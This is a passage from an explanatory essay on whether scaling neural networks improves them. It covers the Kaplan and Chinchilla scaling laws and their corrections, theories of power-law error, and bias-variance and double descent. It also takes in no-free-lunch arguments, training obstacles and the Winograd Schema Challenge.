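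When Hestness and colleagues compared neural networks, however, the better design usually lowered the line without making it steeper. A researcher with the better network needs less data to reach any given error, but still has to multiply the data by the same factor to halve the error. The results were good evidence across several fields that error falls predictably, though the largest experiments were small by later standards.

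### A formula for loss

Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), extended these measurements to transformers that predict text. They varied the model's size, its training data and its compute, some of them over more than six orders of magnitude. When data was plentiful, loss was proportional to N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters, so doubling the parameters cut loss by about 5 per cent. When the model was large enough, loss was proportional to D^−0.095, where D is the number of training tokens, so doubling the data cut loss by about 6 per cent. The network's shape, such as its number of layers for a given size, mattered much less.

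Extended far enough, the curves that Kaplan and colleagues fitted led to a loss of zero, which they knew was impossible. They also calculated that two of their trends would contradict each other at a loss of about 1.7, because a model following the compute trend would by then have a lower loss than its data allowed.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a formula with a floor, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They had trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and they fitted

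L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited data, since even a perfect reader can't know for certain what comes next in a text. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite model, and B/D^β the extra loss from having finite data. These papers use natural logarithms, so one unit of loss is about 1.44 bits.

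To test the formula, the team built Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. N^0.34 is about 4,870, so the model's limited size adds 406.4/4,870, or 0.08, to the predicted loss. D^0.28 is about 2,520, so the limited data adds 410.7/2,520, or 0.16. The predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or 1.94 when the unrounded terms are added. That loss corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about seven equally likely tokens.

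Doubling the data multiplies the last term by 2^−0.28, which reduces it from 0.163 to 0.134. The loss therefore falls by about 0.03, which raises the model's probability for the correct token by about 3 per cent on average. Doubling the model's size instead lowers the loss by about 0.02, and both improvements are small given how expensive each doubling is.

DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, had four times as many parameters as Chinchilla but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Training the two took about the same compute. The formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher, a little worse than the 1.94 it predicts for Chinchilla. Chinchilla did have the lower loss, and it also did better on a wide range of tests. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes the laws as mainly a guide to dividing compute between model size and data.

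The floor makes a large difference to long-range forecasts. Branwen forecast that a thousand times GPT-3's compute would lower the loss by about 0.49. A forum post, *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes*, rewrites Hoffmann's formula in terms of compute alone. Under that version, the same increase lowers the loss by about 0.18, from 1.96 to 1.78. The two formulas came from different collections of text, so the losses are not directly comparable, but the fall is well under half of what Branwen expected.

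### Why the laws of 2020 and 2022 disagreed

The two laws imply very different ways to divide compute between model size and data. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) expresses Kaplan's best model size as proportional to C^0.73, where C is compute, and Hoffmann's as proportional to C^0.50. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The amount of data therefore grows as C^0.27 under Kaplan's law and C^0.50 under Hoffmann's. With ten times the compute, the best model under Kaplan's law is 5.4 times as large and trained on 1.9 times as much text. Under Hoffmann's law, both increase by a factor of about 3.2.

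The researchers disagreed partly because they counted parameters differently. Kaplan's team left out the embedding table, which converts each token in a model's vocabulary into a list of numbers. This table makes up about 31 per cent of the parameters in the smallest version of GPT-2, but less than half of one per cent in GPT-3. As models grow, the count without the table therefore grows faster than the full count, which makes the best model size seem to rise faster with compute than it really does. Pearce and Song used Hoffmann's formula to simulate small models, left out the embeddings, and got an exponent close to Kaplan's. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, reproduced the discrepancy by training small transformers and counting their parameters both ways.

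Hoffmann's team had offered another explanation, based on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. The rate usually shrinks towards zero near the planned end of a run, and this final stage lowers the loss considerably. Kaplan's team used the same schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for models of every size. The loss partway through such a run is higher than it would be if the run had been planned to end there. This made training on less data look less effective than it was, which distorted the comparison between larger models and longer training.

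Diogo Almeida, who worked on training large models at OpenAI at the time, made a blunter accusation in 2026. Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧* reports that he said a bug had made the original law wrong, and blamed the fixed amount of data and the learning-rate schedule. Sander Dieleman, a researcher at DeepMind, commented that the mistake had probably led the industry to waste a great deal of compute on models that were too large and trained too little. GPT-3, for example, trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, while Chinchilla trained on twenty. The explanations are compatible, since the experiments could have had both faults.

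GPT-3's loss fell along the line that OpenAI had forecast. Kaplan's law predicted the loss of models built by Kaplan's method fairly well, and its main error was to rule out a better method. An accurate forecast is therefore weak evidence that the formula behind it is the best description of learning.

Hoffmann's formula needed correcting too. Hoffmann's team had estimated the best model size in three ways, and only the third used the formula. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data from the published plots and repeated the third method. They found that the formula's published values fit the data poorly and disagreed with the other two methods. Margins of error as narrow as those stated would have required more than 600,000 training runs, but the team had probably done fewer than 500. The program that fitted the formula had stopped too early,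 and rounding the results had introduced further errors.

The corrected formula makes little difference to Chinchilla's predicted loss but a large difference to the advice:

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Model term, A and α | 406.4 and 0.34 | 482.0 and 0.348 |
| Data term, B and β | 410.7 and 0.28 | 2,085 and 0.366 |
| Predicted loss for Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |
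| Gain from doubling Chinchilla's data | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Best use of Chinchilla's compute | 32 billion parameters, 3.0 trillion tokens | 73 billion parameters, 1.3 trillion tokens |

DeepMind used its other two methods to choose Chinchilla's size, and the corrected formula agrees with that choice almost exactly. The replication therefore strengthened the 2022 practical conclusion, but also showed that the floor on error is much less certain than a figure like 1.69 suggests.

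### How a good fit can mislead

Errors like these are easy to make, and part of Weng's review discusses how tricky the fitting is in practice. The floor is a particular problem because no experiment measures it directly. Suppose loss follows Hoffmann's formula and the model is so large that only the amount of data affects the loss. The loss is then 2.03 with 100 billion tokens and 1.87 with a trillion. A researcher who assumes there is no floor and fits a power law to those two points gets an exponent of 0.036 instead of the true 0.28. The two curves differ by only about 0.01 between those points, but at a thousand trillion tokens the power law without a floor predicts a loss of 1.46, while the true value would be 1.72.

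Barkeshli and colleagues found the same problem in real fits, where leaving out the floor can reduce an exponent to less than half its proper value. They also say Hoffmann's formula often fits worse than other methods and has little theoretical support. They got more accurate results by fitting a separate curve for each model size or amount of data, and by using a small neural network to predict the loss at sizes in between. Their criticism concerns the formula's shape, and they still found that loss falls as a power law towards a floor.

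In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling and found that most left out details needed to reproduce the work. The papers used different equations, training procedures and fitting methods, and any of these differences could change the conclusions, including the best number of tokens per parameter.

Forecasts can also be only so accurate, because two training runs that differ only in their random starting values end with slightly different losses. MIT EECS's *How to build AI scaling laws for efficient LLM training* reports that researchers who compared many scaling laws with the measured losses of large models concluded that an error of about 4 per cent was the best one could expect, and that a forecast with an error of up to 20 per cent could still help with decisions. For a loss of 1.94, 4 per cent is 0.08, which is more than the gain from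 doubling Chinchilla's data. Twenty per cent is 0.39, which is more than the distance between Chinchilla's predicted loss and the floor. A law with errors that large can help a developer reject a poor design, but it can't be used to predict precisely how much the next doubling will reduce the loss.

### Why error might follow a power law

Researchers have looked for a reason to expect power laws, because a pattern that lacks an explanation could stop without warning. One theory starts from the dimension of the data, meaning the number of independent ways examples vary. Photographs of a face can vary in angle, lighting and expression. If a model handles a new case by comparing it with similar ones it has seen, its error depends on how close the nearest examples are. Halving the gaps between examples takes twice as many examples along a line, four times as many on a flat surface, and 2^d times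 as many in d dimensions.

The typical gap between neighboring examples shrinks as D^(−1/d), where D is the number of examples and d is the dimension of the data. This is a power law whose exponent is small when the data has many dimensions. A model that fits smooth curves between its examples does better than one that copies the nearest example. Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan argued in 2020 that the exponent could then be about 4/d, so an exponent of 0.1 would mean the data has about 40 dimensions. The theory explains why error falls slowly, but the dimension of language is hard to measure independently.

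Another theory is that skills and facts follow a pattern similar to Zipf's law, under which the most common word in English occurs about twice as often as the second most common and three times as often as the third. A model would then learn the common skills and facts first and the rarer ones as it grows. Each further batch comes up less often, so learning it lowers the average loss by less. With the right distribution of frequencies, the remaining loss follows a power law.

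Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether a scaling law requires a Zipf-like pattern in the data. They made a random network of 8,192 points with about 53,000 links, generated random walks along the links, and trained small transformers to predict the next position in each walk. Neither the network nor the walks contained power laws, yet loss still fell as a power law towards a floor as the models and training sets grew. So a Zipf-like pattern is not necessary for a scaling law, though it could still be the main cause in language, which is much more complicated than a random walk.

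The most specific theory so far predicts the exponent before anyone fits a learning curve. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) argue that more data helps mainly by letting a model use words from further back in the text. Distant words are only weakly related to the next one, and in a small training set chance variation hides that relation.

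They measure two properties of a collection of text. The first is how quickly the statistical relation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, and they find that it falls roughly as n^−β. The second is how much uncertainty about the next token falls as a reader sees more of the preceding text. The uncertainty that more context could still remove shrinks as n^−γ, where n is now the number of preceding tokens seen.

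With P training tokens, the chance variation in the measured relation is about 1/√P. The model can detect a relation at distance n only if n^−β is larger than this, so the greatest distance it can use grows as P^(1/(2β)). If it quickly learns to make good use of everything within that distance, the loss above the floor shrinks as

P^(−γ/(2β)).

For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by AI, γ was 0.325 and β was 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.185. With ten times as much text, a model can use context about 3.7 times as long, and its loss above the floor falls by about 35 per cent. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. The researchers then trained transformers on both collections and, without adjusting any number to improve the fit, found that the measured curves agreed with the predictions within the margins of error over most of the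 range.

This strongly supports the idea that the exponent comes from the text, and it would explain why Hestness and colleagues found that better networks lowered the line without changing its slope. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that many deep networks may share the same exponent on a given collection, while shallow networks and simple word-counting models do worse. They leave open whether an undiscovered method would do better.

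The experiments were small, though. The models used relations between tokens at most a few dozen places apart, whereas commercial models train on trillions of tokens and can take in more than 100,000 at a time. The theory also covers only the effect of data. To explain the effect of model size, Yizhou Liu proposes in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* that a network has to store many more features than it has room to keep apart. The features interfere with one another, and the loss from this interference falls in inverse proportion to the network's width. Other parts of the loss fall as more layers average out one another's errors.

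### The largest training runs

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes a forecast that reached much further than that of Cortes and colleagues, who in 1993 had extrapolated only a few times beyond the range of their data. OpenAI's researchers fitted a power law, with a floor below which loss would not fall, to models that had each used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after its training began, without looking at any of its early results, and the prediction was very close.

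In 2024, Meta described how it had planned Llama 3 using experiments of up to 10²² operations. The full model would take 3.8 × 10²⁵, almost four thousand times as many. According to the law fitted to those experiments, the best use of that computation was a model with 402 billion parameters trained on about 16.5 trillion tokens. That is about 41 tokens per parameter, twice Chinchilla's ratio. Meta built a model with 405 billion parameters. The general pattern held across companies, but the exact numbers depended on the data and the training method, so each developer has to measure its own curve.

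There is less evidence from 2025 and 2026 because the leading companies rarely publish the loss of their largest models. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, wrote that its improvement over the previous version was as big as any the team had seen, and that there were "no walls in sight". He credited better pretraining and post-training. He was promoting a product, however, and gave no loss curve to support the claim.

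Reports of diminishing returns don't settle whether loss is still following the predicted curve, because a power law predicts diminishing returns. In the version of Hoffmann's formula that uses compute alone, ten times Chinchilla's compute would lower the loss only from 1.93 to 1.86. A company could use ten times as much compute, be disappointed with the result, and still be exactly on the curve. To show that the curve had failed, someone would have to publish a forecast and a final loss clearly above it, and no leading company seems to have done so. The formula also assumes that the extra text is new and as good as the old, and such text is becoming harder to find.

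### From loss to test scores

Most users care about what a model can do, but scores on particular tasks are harder to forecast than loss. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, studied 66 tasks, such as answering science questions and choosing the most sensible ending for a story. As models trained, their scores rose steadily on some tasks but levelled off or fell on others.

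Forecasters usually assume that a model's score follows an S-shaped curve as loss falls, rising from the level of guessing to some maximum. Hu and colleagues gave this method the true future loss, so it only had to convert loss into a score. Its forecasts were still wrong by 3.56 percentage points on average. On models that differed in design and training data from those used to fit the curves, the errors were about four times as large as on familiar ones.

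Part of the trouble is that two models can have the same average loss while one is better at names and the other at arithmetic. Hu and colleagues trained a small neural network to forecast a model's scores from its earlier scores and the probabilities it gave to 256,000 individual words. The forecasts were off by 1.99 points on average, and the network correctly picked which of two training set-ups would end with the better score 76.6 per cent of the time.

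A version of this network given only the earlier scores, without the loss, beat the S-shaped curves on nine of ten groups of standard tasks. A model's earlier scores on a task usually predicted its later performance on that task better than its exact average loss did. The experiments used small models, with at most 12 billion parameters, so the size of the errors may not apply to the largest systems.

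## Whether large networks overfit or get stuck in training

Scaling laws show larger networks doing better, but before 2014 many researchers had technical reasons to expect the opposite. A network with more parameters than training examples can fit every example, including the mistakes, so it seemed bound to overfit. Training was also unreliable. Gradient descent only moves downhill from its starting point, so it might stop at a poor solution.

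### Bias and variance

Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, gave the best-known account of the overfitting problem. They considered what happens when someone trains the same kind of model many times, each time on a fresh sample of data. For any new case, the expected squared error is

noise + bias² + variance.

Noise is random variation in the correct answers, which no model can predict. Bias is the gap between the model's average prediction and the true average answer. Variance measures how much the predictions change from one training set to another.

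Suppose the true average answer is 10 and the answers scatter around it with a variance of 1. Trained separately on each of three samples, a rigid model predicts 7, 8 and 9. These predictions average 8, so the squared bias is 4, and their variance is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.7. A flexible model predicts 6, 10 and 14. It has no bias, but its variance is (16 + 0 + 16)/3, or about 10.7. Adding the noise variance of 1 gives an expected squared error of 5.7 for the rigid model and 11.7 for the flexible one. Someone with only one training sample gets only one of these predictions, so the flexible model's lack of bias is little help.

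More data can reverse the result. With much larger samples, the flexible model might predict 9, 10 and 11, for an expected error of 1.7. The rigid model might predict 8 every time, and its error would still be 5.

Geman and his colleagues measured both quantities for small networks that had to tell which side of a wavy line a point was on. They trained each network on 100 different samples of 100 points. When the labels near the line were uncertain, a network with five hidden units (units between the input and the output) had a squared bias of about 0.05 and a variance of about 0.13, and a network with one hidden unit did best. When the labels were certain, 15 hidden units did best.

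They accepted that, with unlimited examples, a flexible network would come as close as possible to perfect performance. But for a task such as reading every style of handwriting, they thought that a large enough training set existed only in theory, and that faster computers would not make up for the lack of examples. They concluded that learning complex tasks was "essentially impossible without the a priori introduction of carefully designed biases", meaning built-in assumptions suited to the task. They pointed out that children often remember a new word after hearing it once or twice, which suggests that brains have such assumptions.

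This was a serious argument against scaling up a general-purpose network. It depended partly on how much data anyone could collect and partly on the expectation that variance would keep rising as networks grew.

### Memorising random labels

Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested how much a successful network could memorise. They trained networks on the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, then replaced the real labels with random ones and trained the same networks again. A random label has nothing to do with its picture, so a network can fit it only by memorising it.

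These are the results for two of the networks, without any of the usual measures against overfitting:

| Network | Parameters | Labels | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional (a small version of Inception) | 1.65 million | real | 100% | 85.8% |
| The same | 1.65 million | random | 100% | 9.8% |
| Plain, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | real | 100% | 52.4% |
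| The same | 1.74 million | random | 100% | 10.5% |

Both networks memorised all the random labels, and then did no better than guessing on new pictures. The convolutional network therefore had enough capacity to memorise the real labels too, yet what it learned from them worked on new pictures. The usual measures against overfitting, such as randomly cropping the pictures and penalising large weights, raised its accuracy to at most 89.3 per cent. These measures helped, but they could not be the main reason it generalised.

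The result also held on a larger scale. A full-sized Inception network reproduced 95.2 per cent of the random labels on more than a million ImageNet pictures, although the team had not adjusted the training settings for this task.

Many older guarantees against overfitting depended on how many different patterns a type of model could fit, so they offer no protection for a model that can fit anything. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why these guarantees can't be defended by arguing that training, in effect, restricts a network to simple patterns: a network restricted in that way would have failed to fit the random labels in the experiment.

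The comparison between the two networks partly supports Geman and his colleagues. They had about the same number of parameters, and both could memorise all their training pictures, but the convolutional one was about 33 percentage points more accurate on new pictures because it has a built-in assumption that a pattern means much the same wherever it appears in a picture.

### Error that falls twice

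Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, found that error on new examples could fall, rise and then fall again as a model grew, a pattern they called double descent. If variance always rose with size, the error would follow a U-shaped curve, with no second fall.

In one experiment they trained a two-layer network on 10,000 handwritten digits. The first layer's weights were random and fixed, so training adjusted only the second layer. They varied the number of random features, which are the outputs of the first layer. As they added features, the error on new digits fell, then rose to a peak at 10,000 features, where the model could just fit every training example but was useless for telling new digits apart. With still more features the error fell again, eventually below its earlier minimum.

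A smaller example suggests why. Belkin and colleagues fitted two curves to the same ten points, one using 40 random features and the other 4,000. Both passed through every point, but the larger model's curve was smoother and its weights were smaller (159 versus 695, by one measure). When many curves fit the data, their procedure picks the one with the smallest weights. A larger model has more curves to choose from, including smoother ones. At the peak there are hardly any to choose from, so the fitted curve has to follow every random variation in the data.

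In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, including Ilya Sutskever, found the same pattern in modern networks. They trained convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 after giving 15 per cent of the pictures wrong labels. As width increased, error on new pictures fell, rose and fell again. With the original labels, there was still a peak on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, but only a plateau on CIFAR-10. Error could also fall, rise and fall again during a single long training run.

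Some translation models did worse when trained on 18,000 sentence pairs than on 4,000, because fitting the larger set took nearly all their capacity, which put them near the peak in test error. Geman and his colleagues were right that adding parameters can increase overfitting, but wrong to expect this to continue at every size.

The results from Geman's team may have contained a hint of double descent. When they trained networks on 200 noisy handwritten digits, variance mostly rose with size but dipped in the largest networks. They attributed the dip to complications in training. Belkin and colleagues later found that the peak in test error comes roughly where the number of parameters equals the number of examples times the number of categories, or about 2,000 parameters in this case. The largest network, with 24 hidden units, had about 6,400. However, Geman's team had stopped training early,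 which usually hides double descent.

Double descent is also less general than it first seemed. *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026) re-examined a double-descent curve from neural networks trained on handwritten digits and found that the second fall in error began exactly where the method of setting the starting weights changed. That curve may therefore be an artefact, though the paper still found a second fall in other models. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models scale.

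The largest language models have mostly avoided overfitting in a simpler way, by training on enormous amounts of text. As Branwen notes in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, GPT-3's training covered only about half of its text collection. Most of the text was new to the model when it made its predictions, so memorising earlier passages helped little. Geman and his colleagues had thought that nobody could obtain as many examples as were needed, but the internet provided enough for text.

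### What older theory explains

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), Andrew Gordon Wilson of New York University argues that deep learning is less of an exception than these experiments suggest. He reproduced several of the effects with much simpler models. In one example, he fitted data with a polynomial containing powers of x up to x¹⁵⁰. Training minimised the error plus a penalty on each coefficient, with larger penalties for higher powers. The model fitted a straight line to data that lay on one, but used the high powers to fit pure noise exactly.

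Wilson calls it a soft bias when a model can represent almost anything but favours the simple solutions among those that fit the data. Geman and his colleagues had mostly thought of bias as ruling solutions out, which forces a researcher to choose between a flexible model and one that is unlikely to overfit.

Theory that is decades old can describe such models, because it considers the solution that training found and not everything the model could have learned. In one version, if a trained model can be compressed to C bits, its error rate on new examples will very probably exceed its training error by no more than about

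√(0.69 × C / 2n),

where n is the number of training examples. (This leaves out some small terms.) With CIFAR-10's 50,000 pictures, a network that compresses to 1,400 bits has a gap of at most about 10 percentage points. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels cannot be compressed like that. Each label is one of ten equally likely categories and takes 3.3 bits, so the labels alone need about 166,000 bits. The formula then gives a gap of 107 points, which is no guarantee at all. The same theory therefore separates real learning from memorising, even when the network and its training accuracy are identical.

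These guarantees can be informative for real networks. Wilson cites one that, with 95 per cent confidence, a network with millions of parameters has an error of at most 16.6 per cent on CIFAR-10. But researchers can calculate the guarantee only after training and compressing the network. The theory can be used to confirm that a network has found a simple solution, but it doesn't explain why training found it.

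Researchers can partly explain this. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) measured how many parameters a network effectively uses to make predictions on new pictures. Once networks were large enough to fit all their training data, this number fell as they grew further. Wilson suggests that as a network grows, simple solutions take up a larger share of its possible parameter settings, which makes them easier to find. Zhang and colleagues had suspected that gradient descent favours simple solutions. But Wilson points to experiments in which researchers drew parameters at random until they fit the data. The resulting networks generalised about as well as trained ones, which suggests that gradient descent is not the main reason networks generalise, though the method is too slow to test on large networks.

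Wilson still considers it an open question why larger networks favour simpler solutions, and it isn't clear to him why neural networks are so good at learning useful features of images and text. So although he makes a good case that overfitting theory did not need replacing, nobody could have used it in 2012 to predict how well a larger network would do.

### No free lunch

The no free lunch theorems seem to rule out a general-purpose learner. In the version David Wolpert proved in 1996, every learning method has the same accuracy on cases outside the training data when averaged over all possible problems. For yes-or-no questions, that average is 50 per cent.

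For example, suppose a program has learned from some examples and must now answer yes or no in three new cases. There are eight possible sets of correct answers. If all eight are equally likely whatever the training examples were, any set of guesses will get 1.5 of the three right on average, so a careful method does no better than flipping a coin. People often took this to mean that each kind of problem needs its own specially designed method.

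In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi, Wilson and colleagues (2023) accept the theorem but reject this conclusion. Nearly all the problems the theorem averages over have no pattern. Among all strings of yes-or-no answers of a given length, at most one in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more, whatever the method of compression. By contrast, trained networks can substantially compress the labels of many real datasets.

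The team then tested whether a network designed for one kind of data could learn from another. They arranged tables of figures, including data on airline delays, as pictures and trained convolutional networks on them. The pictures had no meaningful layout, yet the networks learned patterns that provably carried over to new cases. The team also found that GPT-3 gave much higher probabilities to number sequences that a short formula could produce. This bias was stronger in larger versions of GPT-3 and present to some degree even in untrained language models.

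This is a good reply to the claim that every task needs its own method. It does not show that one network can learn everything people care about, because a real problem can have a pattern that a given network is slow to find. The theorem was never a good argument against scaling in particular, because it applies to every learner, including people, who learn many different things with one brain.

Geman and his colleagues seem to have been right that a learner needs some bias, but wrong that designers had to supply a special one for each difficult task. A network can even learn an assumption that engineers used to build in. Wilson cites measurements of vision transformers, which are built without the assumption about position that convolutional networks have. After training, vision transformers could follow that assumption more closely than convolutional networks did.

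### Why researchers feared getting stuck

The other doubt was that training would get stuck. Gradient descent changes the parameters in small steps to reduce the loss, so it can stop at a local minimum, where every small change raises the loss even though other settings would make it much lower. A network with millions of parameters seemed likely to have a great many local minima.

Support vector machines avoided this problem. Corinna Cortes, who had worked on the learning-curve forecasts at Bell Laboratories, published the standard version with Vladimir Vapnik in 1995. The method finds the boundary that separates two categories with the widest possible margin, which in theory also protects against overfitting. Its loss is shaped like a single bowl, so any sound method of going downhill reaches the bottom, and two researchers with the same data and settings get the same answer. When a neural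 network did badly, by contrast, researchers could not easily tell whether its design was wrong or its training had got stuck.

The guarantee covered only the best boundary for a measure of similarity that the researcher had usually chosen in advance. Wilson gives the example of judging which way a face is turned. Two faces turned the same way can have very different pixels, so comparing pixels is a poor guide. A neural network can learn which differences matter.

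In 1992, Geman and his colleagues mentioned the difficulty of finding good minima. *Nature review on Deep Learning by LeCun, Bengio, and Hinton* (2015), a reader's notes on the survey, reports that most researchers had abandoned neural networks by the late 1990s and commonly expected gradient descent to get trapped in poor local minima. According to the survey, this was rarely a problem for large networks in practice.

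Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, offered an explanation for why large networks rarely get stuck in poor local minima. At a local minimum, the error must rise in every direction. If it were equally likely to rise or fall in each direction, independently of the others, the chance of this with 100 parameters would be about one in 10³⁰. Nearly all the points where the slope is zero would be saddle points, where the error rises in some directions and falls in others. The directions are not actually independent, but results from statistical physics about random functions of many variables lead to a similar conclusion. Local minima do occur, but almost all of them are nearly as low as the lowest point.

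Dauphin and colleagues tested this on a small network trained on shrunken images. As the theory predicted, flat spots with higher loss had more directions leading down. The loss can be so nearly flat around a saddle point that training becomes very slow and appears stuck. Some failures blamed on local minima may therefore have come from stopping training too soon.

The result is weaker than the guarantee for support vector machines. *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* proves that every local minimum is as low as any other, but only under a simplifying assumption about how the units behave. *Local minima in training of neural networks* (2016) gives examples of data that produce very poor minima. Wilson describes later experiments that are more encouraging about ordinary cases. Researchers trained the same network from different starting points and found that a simple curved path with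 almost no loss anywhere along it joined the solutions, so they belonged to one connected region of low loss.

### What made deep networks trainable

Large networks also needed better methods because deep ones suffered from vanishing gradients, a problem that has little to do with local minima. To correct a weight in an early layer, back-propagation multiplies one factor for each later layer. The units of the time usually had an S-shaped response with a slope of at most a quarter. Ten such layers can shrink the correction to about a millionth unless large weights make up for it, so the early layers learn almost nothing. Sepp Hochreiter described this problem in a student thesis in 1991.

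Part of the remedy was to choose the random starting weights more carefully. If each layer halves or doubles the signal, it shrinks or grows about a millionfold over 20 layers. In 2010 Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio published a rule that sets the typical size of the weights according to the number of connections, so that signals stay about the same size from layer to layer.

Researchers also switched to rectified linear units, which output zero if their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged, so their slope is exactly 1 whenever they are active. AlexNet used these units. In one test in the AlexNet paper, a small network with them reached a given training error six times as fast as one with S-shaped units.

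Adding layers could still make a network worse. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft trained plain convolutional networks with 20 and 56 layers on CIFAR-10. The deeper network had a higher error on the training images, so overfitting could not be the cause. It should have been able to do at least as well, since 20 of its layers could match the smaller network while the other 36 passed the signal on unchanged, but gradient descent did not find that solution. The team did not think vanishing gradients were to blame either, because their networks already rescaled the signals at each layer.

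Their solution was the residual connection, which adds a block's input x to its output F(x), so that the block passes on x + F(x). If a block isn't needed, training can set F(x) to zero, which is much easier than learning to copy the input through several layers. The slope of x + F(x) is 1 + F′(x), so a correction can also travel back through many blocks without shrinking away. With this change the team trained a network of 152 layers, and a combination of their networks won that year's ImageNet contest with an error of 3.6 per cent. Transformers, including GPT-3, also use residual connections.

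The 56-layer network is a clear case where making a model bigger without a new idea made it worse. But none of these inventions contains knowledge of cats or grammar, and the same few work for pictures, speech and text. The need for them is evidence against the view that size alone was enough, but much weaker evidence against the strong version of the hypothesis, which always allowed for finding an architecture that scales.

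## Whether better prediction brings common sense and reasoning

Researchers learned to train very large networks, and their prediction error fell much as scaling laws had forecast. The ability claim is that as error falls, networks also gain common sense and reasoning. Levesque, Marcus, and Fodor and Pylyshyn all doubted that learning from examples could produce these abilities, and some of their doubts were specific enough to test on later systems.

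### From prediction to understanding

According to Branwen, as a model's loss falls, its remaining mistakes are mostly on rare words that depend on causes, facts and people's intentions. Critics often said that a program could handle the endless variety of unusual situations only by truly generalising and reasoning. Branwen replied in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that, if so, a model that does handle them must have learned to generalise and reason.

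The pseudonymous blogger nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, broke the enthusiasts' argument into four steps:

1. Loss will keep falling as companies add compute and data.
2. It could go on falling until only the true randomness of text is left.
3. A model that reached that point would have a large share of all human abilities, because people use those abilities when they write. It could continue a textbook on advanced geometry, or invent the arguments that leading economists would make against each other in a debate.
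4. These abilities arrive early enough for an affordable increase in scale to bring them.

nost accepted the first three steps and doubted the fourth. Most of the abilities that people care about might depend on the last sliver of loss, which could be too thin to measure.

Branwen's example of pronouns makes this a reasonable worry. If one word in 10,000 is a pronoun with two possible meanings that only common sense can decide between, a model that learns to pick the right one instead of guessing lowers its average loss by 0.0001 bits per word. Doubling Chinchilla's training data lowers its loss by about 300 to 400 times as much, so researchers have to test for this ability separately.

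nost expected larger models to become more reliable at what small ones could already do, and not to be "smart" in any way that GPT-2 was not. By the time the draft came out in November 2021, nost no longer fully endorsed all of it, but this was a clear forecast that later results could contradict.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern proposed the best-known test of common sense in their 2012 paper *The Winograd Schema Challenge*. In each question, a machine must work out what a pronoun refers to, and changing a word changes the answer. Levesque later discussed this kind of question in his 2013 lecture. The test was meant as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. The three disliked that test because a machine has to lie about things like its height or its parents, and because two judges can read the same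 conversation and disagree. A Winograd question has one right answer, and anyone can mark it.

In their first example, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it's too big", and the question is what is too big. If "small" replaces "big", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. The test uses only one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A trick that ignores the changed word, such as always picking the nearer noun, gives the same answer to both sentences, so it has a 50% chance of being right.

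Levesque and his co-authors also ruled out pairs in which the changed word gave the answer away. If women stopped taking pills because "they were pregnant", a program could tell who "they" were while ignoring most of the sentence, since pills are never pregnant. In a sentence where a racing car zoomed past a school bus because "it was going so fast", they replaced the racing car with a delivery truck, because "racing car" and "fast" often occur together. They called the test "Google-proof", meaning that access to a huge amount of text would probably not help much. They claimed that a program would have to work out what was going on to do better than guessing.

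For several years the results supported their view. The contest ran only once, in 2016, with six entries (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022, *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*). The best entry scored 58 per cent on a preliminary set of 60 pronoun questions, and none did much better than chance. The company Nuance had offered $25,000 for a program that came close to human accuracy. It withdrew the prize in 2018 because nobody had won it (Lo, Sadrzadeh and Mansfield, 2023, *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality*).

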